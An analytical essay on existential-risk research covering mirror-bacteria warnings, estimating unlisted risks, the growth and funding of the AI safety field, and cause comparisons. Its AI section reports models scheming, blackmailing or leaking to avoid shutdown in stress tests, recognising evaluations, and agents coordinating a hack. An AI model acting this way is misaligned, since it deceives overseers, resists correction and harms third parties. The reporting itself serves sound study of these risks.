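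Adamala and colleagues give no probability, but write that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Smith thinks countermeasures could protect at least fairly small human populations and enough food for humanity to survive. The case for a global catastrophe is therefore stronger than the case for extinction, though the survival of only a few protected settlements could still be an existential catastrophe if civilisation never recovered.

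### The warnings of 1992 and 2010

In 1992 a team reported the first mirror-image protein. Chemists at Purdue University replied in a letter to *Science* that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life, and that anyone hoping to make it should first consider the matter in detail. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), given to a workshop on mirror biology, quotes the letter and a 2010 *Wired* article, which pointed out that mirror life would have no predators or diseases to limit it. The economist Robin Hanson also raised the danger at about that time, according to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks*.

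These warnings contained much of the later argument, but nobody followed them up. The science writer Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, gives several reasons. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says the argument seemed almost purely theoretical twenty years ago because chemists were so far from making a cell. The relevant knowledge was also scattered. Chemists did not know how far biologists had got in building artificial cells, biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become, and neither knew much immunology. Karnofsky had similarly looked for experts on AI risk and concluded that no academic field was responsible for the question.

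An assessment in 1992 might have been wrongly reassuring. When the immunologist Timothy Hand first heard about mirror life in 2024, he was not worried, because the body can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he looked at the earlier steps, because the body has to detect an invader before it makes antibodies in quantity. Ruslan Medzhitov, Hand's co-author on the *Science* article, helped to establish that dependence in the late 1990s, so an expert panel in 1992 could easily have stopped at Hand's first answer.

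### How the 2024 assessment came about

In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were among their favourites. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who was there, told Ornes. He recalls that no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease was present. The foundation funded some early work, and public funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

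Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone on its biosecurity team suggested looking at mirror life. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt had helped invent gene drives, which can spread a genetic change through a wild population, and then argued for limits on their use. The more he read about mirror life, the more he worried. In February 2022 he described his concerns to Relman over dinner, hoping Relman would tell him what he had missed.

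Relman could not tell him. He consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and each of them found something new in the argument. In late 2023 and early 2024 the inquiry grew into a working group, which asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Glass joined after Relman and a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy visited him and went through the arguments on both sides. He has said he started to feel ill when he realised where his twenty years of work might lead. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had shared the first National Science Foundation grant for mirror-life technology, is embarrassed that she did not see the danger first.

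The group published its article with a 299-page technical report. According to the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from mirror bacteria*, the authors included leading experts in immunology, plant pathology, ecology and evolutionary biology. Most were sceptical at first. Several had grants, projects and long-held ambitions to lose, so their conclusion deserves more weight than an alarm raised by people whose funding depends on the danger.

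The assessment was less independent than a list of 38 names suggests, because the authors worked through one shared analysis and experts who stayed unconvinced had little reason to sign it. Open Philanthropy was also involved at almost every stage. It paid Esvelt, helped fund the technical report and is one of several donors to the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit directed by Smith. The fund now coordinates work on the risk and prompted the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). None of this makes the immunology wrong, but an assessment by a second team with a different funder and no part in the first report would be better evidence than another dozen signatures.

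### Objections

Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, says that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think it is too early for a broad moratorium that could stop medical research. The researchers who issued the warning agree that the capability is at least a decade away, and most do not want to restrict mirror molecules in general. They disagree with Zhu mainly about where to stop. Adamala would stop before making mirror versions of ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, but Zhu thinks mirror ribosomes could help to produce medicines.

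Another objection is that reversing a molecule does not always hide it from the immune system. Some sugars on the surface of cells, including those of disease-causing organisms, exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and the immune system can recognise both. How much this helps depends on whether recognising a few molecules is enough to trigger a full response, and the immune disorders give some reason to doubt that it is. Both the critics and Adamala and colleagues favour experiments with harmless mirror molecules, which could narrow the question.

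Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, ranks mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants more study because so much is unknown. Esvelt replies that nobody has seriously tried to refute the hypothesis. The lack of a serious attempt supports the hypothesis less when so few people have worked on the question. Smith estimated in 2025 that about ten people in the world worked on it full-time.

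Testing how dangerous a mirror bacterium is would require making one, which is what researchers need to avoid. McCarty and Moorhouse conclude in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that the risks are uncertain and that "it is best not to find out". This is reasonable because mirror bacteria seem to offer so little. Other methods can make the same molecules, so little would be lost by forgoing the bacteria, even if the danger turns out to be small. Researchers would need much better evidence before giving up a technology with large benefits.

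### What institutions did

Institutions responded quickly to a danger that nobody had assessed a few years before. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. British officials wrote that governments should prevent their creation, and a German expert committee endorsed the analysis of the risks. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other science funders said they would not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe.

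In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board judged in *Mirror Life* that the risks from self-replicating mirror life were "extraordinarily high" and those from mirror molecules low. It called for a global forum to agree on limits. In July the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) banned federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. The policy also requires institutions that take federal money for life sciences to report any such work that others pay for. It only encourages institutions that take no such money to adopt similar oversight, and an interagency group is to explore rules for privately funded research.

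There is still no binding international ban on creating mirror life. In The Straits Times commentary *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, researchers who co-hosted a meeting on the subject in Singapore in September 2026 describe continuing disagreement about how early in the research to set a limit. They suggest closer scrutiny at each stage instead of a single limit. It is also uncertain how soon mirror life could be created. Smith told 80,000 Hours that most synthetic biologists who work on this say 10 to 30 years, but he thinks these estimates leave out how much advanced AI might speed up the work.

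### Unknown, or known and unexamined

Step 2 of the argument holds that when few groups study existential risk, much of the possibility space goes unexplored. Mirror life supports this, with the qualification that people had already thought of the danger by 1992. For about thirty years, though, nobody brought together enough specialists to work out whether it was real. A possibility can therefore be on record but still unexplored in practice. Some of the most useful work may be checking old warnings that people found plausible but never investigated.

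One case cannot show how many others there are. Newspapers report the alarms that survive scrutiny and seldom the ones that a week's reading shows to be unfounded. Smith started by assuming that a strange claim about science ending the world is probably false. If Open Philanthropy's team examined five such ideas and one held up, the ideas not yet examined are alarming, but much less so if it examined five hundred.

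Horizon scans are a more systematic way to look for emerging dangers. Typically, a panel of experts nominates issues, scores them privately, discusses them and scores them again. This gets unfamiliar ideas considered and reduces the influence of the most vocal member. Dal Prá and colleagues ran a scan on global catastrophic risks in 2024. The results of a scan depend heavily on who takes part. At the meeting in Virginia, which was not a horizon scan for dangers, some 30 well-informed people discussed mirror bacteria and recommended pursuing them.

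Comparing two separate panels' lists of risks can give a rough idea of how many both have missed. Astronomers use the same reasoning to check their catalogue of asteroids. Suppose each panel lists 20 risks and 12 appear on both lists. The second panel named 60 per cent of the first panel's risks, so if it is equally good at finding the others, its 20 risks are 60 per cent of about 33. Together the panels have named 28, so both have missed about five. But if neither panel includes an immunologist, both will miss the same risks, and the true number missed will be higher.

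### Where a new risk goes in the total

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the existential risk from unforeseen human causes at 1 in 30, about thirty times his figure for nuclear war. He argues that scientists asked in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years would have missed most of those in his book, and he saw no sign that people were discovering new risks more slowly than before. His estimate is a judgment rather than a calculation, but omitting it would have implied a risk of zero, which is harder to defend.

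Whether the discovery of a new risk should raise the total depends on such an allowance. Suppose the listed risks add up to 10 per cent, and researchers then discover a danger that they put at 1 per cent. (Adding percentages is slightly inaccurate, but near enough here.)

| | Listed risks | Allowance for unlisted risks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance, before the discovery | 10% | 0% | 10% |
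| No allowance, after it | 11% | 0% | 11% |
| Allowance of 3%, before the discovery | 10% | 3% | 13% |
| Allowance of 3%, after it | 11% | 2% | 13% |

If an estimate of existential risk includes no allowance for unknown risks, every discovery raises the total, and the risk seems to grow with the number of people studying it. With an allowance, a discovery may only move a percentage point from the unknown risks to the known ones. Mirror life could have been counted under Ord's allowance for unknown risks or under engineered pandemics, which he also put at 1 in 30. Someone who had accepted his figures would not necessarily have had to raise the total in 2024.

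The last row assumes that the discovery says nothing about what else is out there, which is too simple. Suppose there are either few unlisted risks, worth 1 per cent in all, or many, worth 5 per cent, and both are equally likely. The allowance is then 3 per cent. A search has a 20 per cent chance of finding something if there are few and a 60 per cent chance if there are many, so overall it has a 40 per cent chance. If it succeeds, "many" becomes three times as likely as "few", and the estimate for everything outside the original list rises to 4 per cent. If it finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 2.3 per cent. Before the search, the average of the two results is

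> 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 2.33% = 3%

which is the original allowance. This always happens when the estimates follow the rules of probability, because today's estimate is already an average over everything that the search might show. Someone who expects research to raise their estimate on average believes that the current figure is too low, and should raise it now.

The rule concerns the average, so one direction can still be much more likely than the other. The asteroid search was almost certain to lower the estimated risk, with a very small chance of raising it enormously. An outsider can also predict how someone else's estimates will move without contradicting the rule. If researchers add up the risks they have listed and allow nothing for those they haven't, anyone can predict that their total will rise. When published estimates keep moving in one direction, the most likely explanation is that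 the people who made them left something out.

### What a search is worth if the estimate stays put

Research can be very valuable even if nobody expects it to change the estimate on average, because it changes what people do. GiveWell's case illustrated this with a donor choosing between charities. Research on existential risk can also lower the danger itself.

Suppose a hundred lines of research each have a 1 per cent chance of hiding a danger that would add two percentage points to the risk of extinction. Together they add about two points. Assessing all hundred would find, on average, one real danger and ninety-nine false alarms. The assessment alone would not change the average estimate of two points, but if people then stopped the dangerous line and removed 80 per cent of its risk, the added risk would fall to 0.4 points. Without the assessment, they could get the same protection only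 by stopping all hundred lines, which no government would do.

A discovery like mirror life can therefore make work on existential risk more worthwhile without making the world look more dangerous. In 80,000 Hours' framework, it can make existential risk as a whole more solvable without changing its scale, because funders can refuse to support dangerous research only once they have identified the danger. Smith thinks an extra person working on mirror life would have a huge impact and could become a country's leading expert on mirror-life policy within months. He is recruiting, which is a reason to discount his estimate somewhat, but a field with ten full-time people and dozens of national regulators to deal with probably does have easy work left.

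### Publicity as a cost of exploration

Malicious people can learn about dangers from the research that looks for them, so biosecurity researchers often keep their worst concerns private. The group studying mirror life consulted in private for almost three years. Before publishing, its members briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore, and reached the Chinese government indirectly.

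The technical report accepts that publicity is not always the best response to a threat, but gives two reasons for it in the case of mirror bacteria. First, well-meaning scientists were already working towards creating them, and their funders would not stop without knowing why. Second, the technical barriers were still high, so publication gave little practical help to anyone who wanted to do harm, and there was still time to build safeguards that would keep the barriers high.

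A made-up example shows how much depends on the first reason. Suppose well-meaning scientists have a 10 per cent chance of eventually creating the organism and malicious people a 0.5 per cent chance. If a warning cuts the first figure to 1 per cent and doubles the second to 1 per cent, the total falls from 10.5 to 2 per cent. If no well-meaning scientist would have created it even without the warning, the same warning doubles the danger, from 0.5 to 1 per cent. The success of the mirror-life warning is therefore a poor guide to publishing on a pathogen that only a terrorist would want. Smith now worries most about malicious actors, as one would expect if the warning had persuaded nearly everyone else.

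Secrecy also hinders research. A commenter on *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* welcomed a worst case in biology that people could discuss openly, because outsiders had been unable to judge how serious such risks were. Another had heard much less about biosecurity than about other causes, and wondered whether that was due to secrecy or neglect. Outsiders cannot check secret work, so a field with good reasons for secrecy may still be badly under-evaluated.

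## Artificial intelligence: from a few small groups to a large field

Far more people work on the safety of artificial intelligence than on mirror life. In 2014 a few small non-profits worked on AI safety, and the largest had about $1.1 million a year. By 2025 roughly a thousand people worked on it, and one funder expects to give over $1 billion in 2026. If risks go unexamined because money and people are short, coverage of AI risks should be improving as that shortage ends.

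### How the field grew

*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) traces the field's history through 323 dated events, such as foundings, papers and grants. Only nine of these date from before 2014, and six of those nine concerned general strategy or the mathematics of idealised agents. Funding grew after the Puerto Rico conference of 2015. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety rose from about $1.2 million that year to $43.2 million in 2017, though $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory.

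Around 2020 it became clear that if powerful AI came, it would probably come from large neural networks, and researchers turned from theory to experiments on real models. Companies and governments soon joined them. Britain set up a safety institute in 2023 with £100 million, and several other governments created or funded similar bodies. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish rules for handling severe risks. Researchers account for 56 per cent of the events in the history up to 2013 and 29 per cent from 2024 on. In that later period, companies account for 26 per cent and government bodies 24 per cent.

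The history is less reliable about money. It claims that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, but it lists only about $335 million in grants of all kinds from 2024 to mid-2026. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that this funder alone committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes recruiting and training people.

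### Counting people, papers and money

*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised 80,000 Hours' estimate from 300 full-time workers to 400. Such estimates come from the 80,000 Hours profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. In a discussion of the profile, its author explains that they exclude people still training for the field and people who only help indirectly, such as the staff of 80,000 Hours.

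A tally from September 2025 used a looser rule. It added up the estimated staff of about 115 organisations and reached 1,100 people, of whom 600 did technical work and 500 worked in areas such as policy and advocacy. It missed many academics and Chinese groups, and it listed one organisation twice. A researcher at a Berkeley centre listed with 10 people said it had about 18, and someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

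80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control alone (giving AI systems the intended goals and keeping people in charge of them). In a reply to a reader, Todd was fairly confident that thousands of people work on misalignment, but not tens of thousands. Most of the gap between 600 and several thousand probably depends on whether one counts people outside the dedicated organisations.

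The next table compares the main counts. The figures for papers come from *A genealogy of AI safety*, which reports a single search of preprints (papers posted before peer review). The funder is Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Its figures up to 2021 cover technical safety, and the later ones also cover security and fieldbuilding.

| Year | People | Largest funder's grants | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
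| 2016 | | $6.6 million | |
| 2021 | | $81.7 million | 351 |
| 2022 | 400 | | 427 |
| 2024 | | $168 million | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,100 | $351 million | 3,813 |
| 2026 | | over $1 billion (expected) | |

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of papers grew ninefold, while the number of people grew less than threefold. Either many of the authors work outside the organisations in the tally, which seems more likely, or each person now writes three times as much.

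The measured size of the field depends as much on definitions as on growth. The search found 890 AI safety papers for 2023. Jehn and colleagues found a little over 150 documents that year on all existential and global catastrophic risks, and around a quarter of those concerned AI, so the two counts of AI work differ by a factor of more than 20. Most AI safety papers evidently do not use the vocabulary of existential risk. Estimates of the largest funder's AI safety grants in 2024 range from $28 million for a narrow category of technical research to the $168 million in the table.

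Across philanthropy, the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists eleven funders, whose grants total roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Some of this money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and several of the 2026 figures are guesses based on half a year's grants. The totals exclude government funding and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In a hiring notice earlier in 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) expected to allocate about $1 billion to AI safety and catastrophic biological risks combined, and AI safety alone is now on course to exceed that.

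### Is it still neglected?

aaboyles, in *aaboyles's Shortform*, is a donor who used to favour bed nets and now expects AI to cause an existential catastrophe within years. The post nevertheless sees essentially no room for more money in the amounts that people who are not wealthy can give. Others think that only part of the field has enough. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, a post from 2026, argues that donors gain little by funding research that companies want anyway, and that political advocacy is much shorter of money.

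80,000 Hours, by contrast, ranks AI among the world's most pressing problems partly because so few people work on it, and says that many AI risks other than loss of control each have only tens of people working on them. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* considers a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year a reasonable bet, because the problem is so important and, in their view, nobody else is working on it effectively. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Both organisations are recruiting, so they have a reason to emphasise the shortage.

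The two sides can agree on every figure and still disagree, because they use different denominators. The table compares the expected $1.8 billion with four other sums. The first three are 80,000 Hours' estimates. The fourth, $300 billion, is an assumption, because 80,000 Hours says only that AI companies have raised hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Compared with | Amount | AI safety philanthropy is |
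|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy against factory farming | $400 million | 4.5 times as large |
| Philanthropy for pandemic prevention | $1 billion | 1.8 times as large |
| Philanthropy on climate change | $6–10 billion | 18 to 30 per cent as large |
| Spending on building AI | $300 billion | 0.6 per cent as large |

AI safety is well funded compared with pandemic prevention, but its funding is tiny compared with the AI industry's. The gap with the industry is smaller when measured in people. 80,000 Hours thinks that fewer than 10,000 researchers work on frontier AI, so the thousand or so people working on alignment and control amount to at least one for every ten. By that measure, the field looks about 17 times less neglected than it does in dollars, presumably because AI companies spend so much on chips and data centres.

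Any budget can look small when divided by large enough stakes. If AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive, that would be 80 million expected deaths, and $1.8 billion would be about $22 per expected death. This is a good reason to care about the problem, but it doesn't show what another $22 would achieve.

The value of an extra dollar depends on the field's own budget and on how much useful work remains. Spending on data centres changes neither directly, though it can create useful work, because more capable systems are more dangerous and each new one gives researchers something else to test. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If the rest of the field's budget grew at the same rate and the amount of useful work stayed the same, the next dollar now achieves a sixth as much as in 2024 with logarithmic returns, or about half as much with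 the flatter curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar would achieve as much as in 2024 only if the amount of useful work had also grown sixfold.

Some evidence suggests that the field grew quickly. One of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers reported that the technical team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, while the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same. This would make sense if the main limit had been the number of people assessing proposals. But the grantmaker was judging the team's own choices before it was possible to know what most of the research would achieve.

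The answer may also differ for money and labour. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint. If so, an experienced grantmaker may do more good now than in 2014, even though a dollar does much less. Small donors can also do more than top up large grants. Individuals can fund political campaigns and lobbying, whereas Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, cannot fund campaigns and can do little to support lobbying.

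### Which topics the new work went to

The field now has more organisations, but the people at its technical organisations are spread unevenly across topics. The September 2025 tally gives a rough breakdown when these organisations are sorted by main topic. Around 120 people worked at organisations devoted to interpretability, which tries to explain what goes on inside a model, and another 100 at ones that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Only about 11 worked at organisations devoted to control, and about 11 at ones that study how several AI systems interact. Eight worked on the abstract theory of agents, once the core of the field, and two on the danger that AI makes a bad political order permanent.

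These categories are crude. All 40 people credited to Anthropic appear under interpretability, whatever they worked on, and a third of the total falls under "miscellaneous". Some policy groups also study the political dangers. But reclassifying a few dozen people would still leave the distribution uneven.

*A genealogy of AI safety* records 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year. Many had one to five people, and they clustered in interpretability, AI security and the monitoring of models' written reasoning. As in the earlier example of groups choosing among 200 questions, the newer organisations seem to have done more to check work on questions already being studied than to take up new ones.

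Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers help to train a model, began partly as safety research but may hardly count as such now. Papers on it and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, because it had become a standard way to train commercial chatbots. If the combined search for safety papers picked up all of these, they make up nearly half of the 2025 total. Interpretability papers rose from 69 to 657 over the same period, slightly more slowly than the total. The total grew elevenfold, but much of that increase may be ordinary product development rather than research on catastrophic risk.

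*Effective altruism in the age of AGI* lists several subjects as neglected: the welfare and character of AI systems, their power to persuade people and disrupt what people believe, and the concentration of power among a few humans. In 2024 Todd also thought people might be paying too much attention to misalignment and too little to misuse and concentrated power. He found very little work on problems that would remain even if AI systems did what their makers wanted.

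Someone who thinks loss of control is by far the most likely catastrophe can defend the imbalance, but that defence weakens as the field grows, as it did in the example based on Kitcher's work. With 600 technical researchers, leaving a topic to two people is reasonable only if the topic is very unlikely to matter, few researchers are suited to it, or others are already covering it.

### Who pays, and for what

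Funding helps explain which topics grew. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability, which suggests that companies and general grants paid for most of that work. It finds about $97 million for evaluations, mostly from government bodies in 2024 and 2025. The British institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in 2025, and its evaluations have shifted towards cyberattacks. Investors have put about $268 million into start-ups that sell safety and security products. Because investors expect a return, these firms need to work on problems that customers will pay to solve, and extinction risk is not obviously one of them.

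Philanthropic funding is becoming less concentrated. By the bulletin's estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the listed funders' money in 2025 and will supply about 56 per cent in 2026. Its own sources of money have also become more varied. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures, though that figure covers all its causes.

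But the funders are less independent than their number suggests. Jaan Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he and Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two people behind Good Ventures, helped start a newer fund, Lightcone Commons. The same funders often support several large grantees. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences among that research group's main backers.

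In at least one case, extra funders widened coverage. Good Ventures stopped supporting research on digital sentience, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Longview now runs a fund for digital minds, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, supports work on AI welfare and on cooperation between AI systems. Todd hoped an independent foundation would fill this kind of gap.

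Faster grantmaking may weaken the checks on grants. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants over $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and one $10 million grant took 12 days from the first conversation. If the danger is a few years away, slow grantmaking does real harm. But when a field grows sixfold in two years and fewer people review each decision, donors should expect more mistakes along with the extra work.

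The next large donors may come from the AI companies. The bulletin projects that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give $250 million in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their wealth. Their pledges, which are not legally binding, were worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation. Such sums would end the field's dependence on one foundation, but several people in the field fear that the new donors might favour technical research over campaigns to restrict the companies. Most of the Anthropic money has not arrived yet, so it is too early to tell whether they are right.

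### Work the companies would have done anyway

An AI company has commercial reasons to make its products behave well, since harmful products damage its brand and invite lawsuits and regulation. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* argues that the company will pay for safety until another dollar spent on it earns no more than a dollar spent on making AI more capable. Outsiders who do commercially useful safety research then mostly replace work that the company would have paid for.

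For example, a donor might spend $10 million on research when a company would have done 80 per cent of it anyway. The donor adds $2 million worth of research and saves the company $8 million, which it can spend on more powerful models. According to the post, this last effect is small for now because safety budgets are small. A comment on *The AI people have been right a lot* applies the same reasoning to the past, suggesting that companies would probably have studied interpretability without a safety movement, because customers do not want a black box.

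This is plausible for research that improves next year's product, but much less plausible for research on dangers that customers have not yet encountered. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power over four years. It disbanded the team ten months later, after both leaders left. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* accepts this distinction and exempts more ambitious research from its argument. It also sees value in companies employing people who care about extinction, because others might fix only the visible problems.

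The post also argues that visible accidents serve as warning signs. They make companies and governments take more care, which reduces accidents and eventually leads to complacency. Safety work that mainly prevents small accidents may therefore do little good in the long run, and could do harm by delaying regulation. The post argues that more warning signs would be good while AI is still too weak to take over the world, and that companies should not yet install some of the safeguards researchers have designed.

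That plan is risky because it requires someone to know when AI is close to being able to take over, and the post acknowledges that people may be very unsure about this. It also assumes that accidents lead to good laws, whereas Karnofsky worried in 2016 that alarm in the media would produce premature or harmful regulation. Prepared advocates would be useful after an accident whether or not anyone had allowed it to happen, so the argument for advocacy does not need the risky part of the plan. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* also argues for shifting effort toward advocacy, but its author runs a think tank that does such work and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

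### Experiments that need a laboratory

*Have we already lost?* (2026) claims that Anthropic now employs more than half of the field's safety talent, weighted by skill. The September 2025 tally lists only 40 of about 620 technical staff there. If both were right and nothing had changed in between, the average safety researcher at Anthropic would have to carry more weight than 14 researchers elsewhere. More likely, the tally undercounts the company, the claim is exaggerated, or both. But even a much smaller share would give one company a great deal of influence over which questions the field studies.

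One defence of this concentration is that large laboratories can do experiments that small groups cannot. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method for turning a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 16 to 26 per cent of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1 per cent of ordinary use. Outsiders could hardly have made that comparison, because they lacked access to the model's internal workings and to records of its ordinary use. The result matters for the whole field because a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently at other times.

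The same advantage makes such findings hard to check. If only the developer can run an experiment, the public has to rely on a company's account of its own product, however careful its researchers are. Partnerships help somewhat. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent group, reported on training that reduced a model's hidden misbehaviour about thirtyfold without eliminating it. Coefficient Giving also encourages the groups it funds to ask for more computing power, and has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an independent laboratory. With larger budgets, outside groups could repeat more of the companies' experiments, at least on models they can access.

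### What the work did to the estimates

In 2016 Karnofsky estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution would arrive within 20 years. He thought the systems of the time did not pose catastrophic risks. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, given the precautions people would take.

Forecasters have since come to expect such AI much sooner. According to 80,000 Hours, since 2020 the median forecast for general AI on the prediction site Metaculus has fallen from 50 years away to five. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 13 years earlier than in the same survey a year before.

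Researchers also largely gave up the idea that a mathematical theory of agents would come first and guide how safe machines were built. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted MIRI's main agenda in 2016, and in 2024 MIRI turned from research to communications and policy. Karnofsky had once expected AI methods to change so much that early technical work would be irrelevant. He had mostly dropped that objection by 2016, but it proved fairly accurate for the theoretical part of the field.

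Evidence has grown most for the worry that AI systems will deceive people or resist control. In December 2024 Apollo Research found that five of the six frontier models it tested schemed, meaning they covertly pursued other goals. In stress tests that Anthropic ran on 16 models in 2025, models resorted to blackmail or leaks to avoid being shut down. Researchers designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results show what models can do under pressure, not how often they do it in normal use. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. The hack shows that such behaviour is not limited to artificial tests, though it was still far from a catastrophe.

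These findings bear on whether AI systems misbehave, but only weakly on whether such misbehaviour would lead to extinction, which also depends on how capable the systems become and how people respond. The evidence therefore need not bring experts' estimates closer. Suppose a set of results is twice as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as it is otherwise. Someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 1 per cent should raise it to about 2 per cent, and someone who put it at 50 per cent should raise it to about 67 per cent. Both would have responded correctly to the same evidence, but the gap between them would have widened from 49 percentage points to about 65.

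Agreement that the question is serious has grown. In 2016 Karnofsky found "very large differences of opinion" about the size of the accident risk. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited researchers in the subject, and the heads of the three leading AI companies. But someone could sign this statement whether they put the risk at 1 per cent or 50 per cent. The comment on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* warns against treating the case as settled while markets and most of the field still disagree.

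Both aaboyles and the head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking have come to expect powerful AI sooner, but they disagree about what to do. The first doubts that any of the projects wealthy donors fund will succeed, while the second wants to fund more of them as fast as possible. Shorter timelines make the problem more urgent, but they also leave less time for research and new organisations to achieve anything. A donor who accepts the shorter timelines still has to judge how much money can do in a few years. The field's growth has so far produced much better evidence about the danger than about what money can do in that time.

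## Rethink Priorities: comparing existential risk with global health and animal welfare

A donor who accepts that AI is dangerous still has to ask whether the next dollar would do more good reducing that danger than funding a malaria programme or a campaign for farmed animals. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that Hurford co-founded, has tried to compare existential-risk reduction as a whole with global health and animal welfare, but its answers depend heavily on inputs that nobody has measured.

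### What each cause receives

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, estimated in 2025 that aid for health in poorer countries had fallen by about a fifth in a year, to $39.1 billion. The other figures in the table are the latest from earlier sections.

| Cause | Annual spending | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | $39.1 billion | aid from governments and foundations | Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation |
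| Climate change | $6–10 billion | philanthropy | 80,000 Hours |
| Existential risk | about $1.6 billion | philanthropy for AI safety ($550 million), pandemic prevention ($1 billion) and nuclear security ($30 million) | *AI safety funder bulletin*, 80,000 Hours, Todd |
| Farmed-animal welfare | $400 million | philanthropy against factory farming | 80,000 Hours |

These definitions differ a lot. The global health figure includes government aid but leaves out what poor countries spend on their own hospitals. The climate figure would be well over a hundred times as large if it included public and private investment in clean energy. Most spending on pandemic prevention would be worthwhile even if no pandemic could cause extinction, and without that spending the existential-risk total is about $580 million. But AI safety funders expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025.

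On these figures, farmed-animal welfare gets a quarter as much funding as existential-risk reduction. If returns are logarithmic and all else is equal, the next dollar would do four times as much good in farmed-animal welfare as in existential-risk reduction. A donor who favours existential-risk reduction therefore needs reasons besides neglect, such as the size of the stakes or evidence that the work succeeds.

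### From randomised trials to expert judgment

Global health has the best evidence of this kind. A 2018 Cochrane review of bed nets pooled five trials with about 130,000 participants and found that nets reduced child deaths by 17 per cent. GiveWell combines such results with cost data in published spreadsheets, so anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and see how the result changes.

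Evidence on farmed animals is more mixed. Campaigners can check whether a company has kept its promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, but no trial can show how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a person's. For existential risk, researchers mostly rely on expert judgment and models of events that have never happened.

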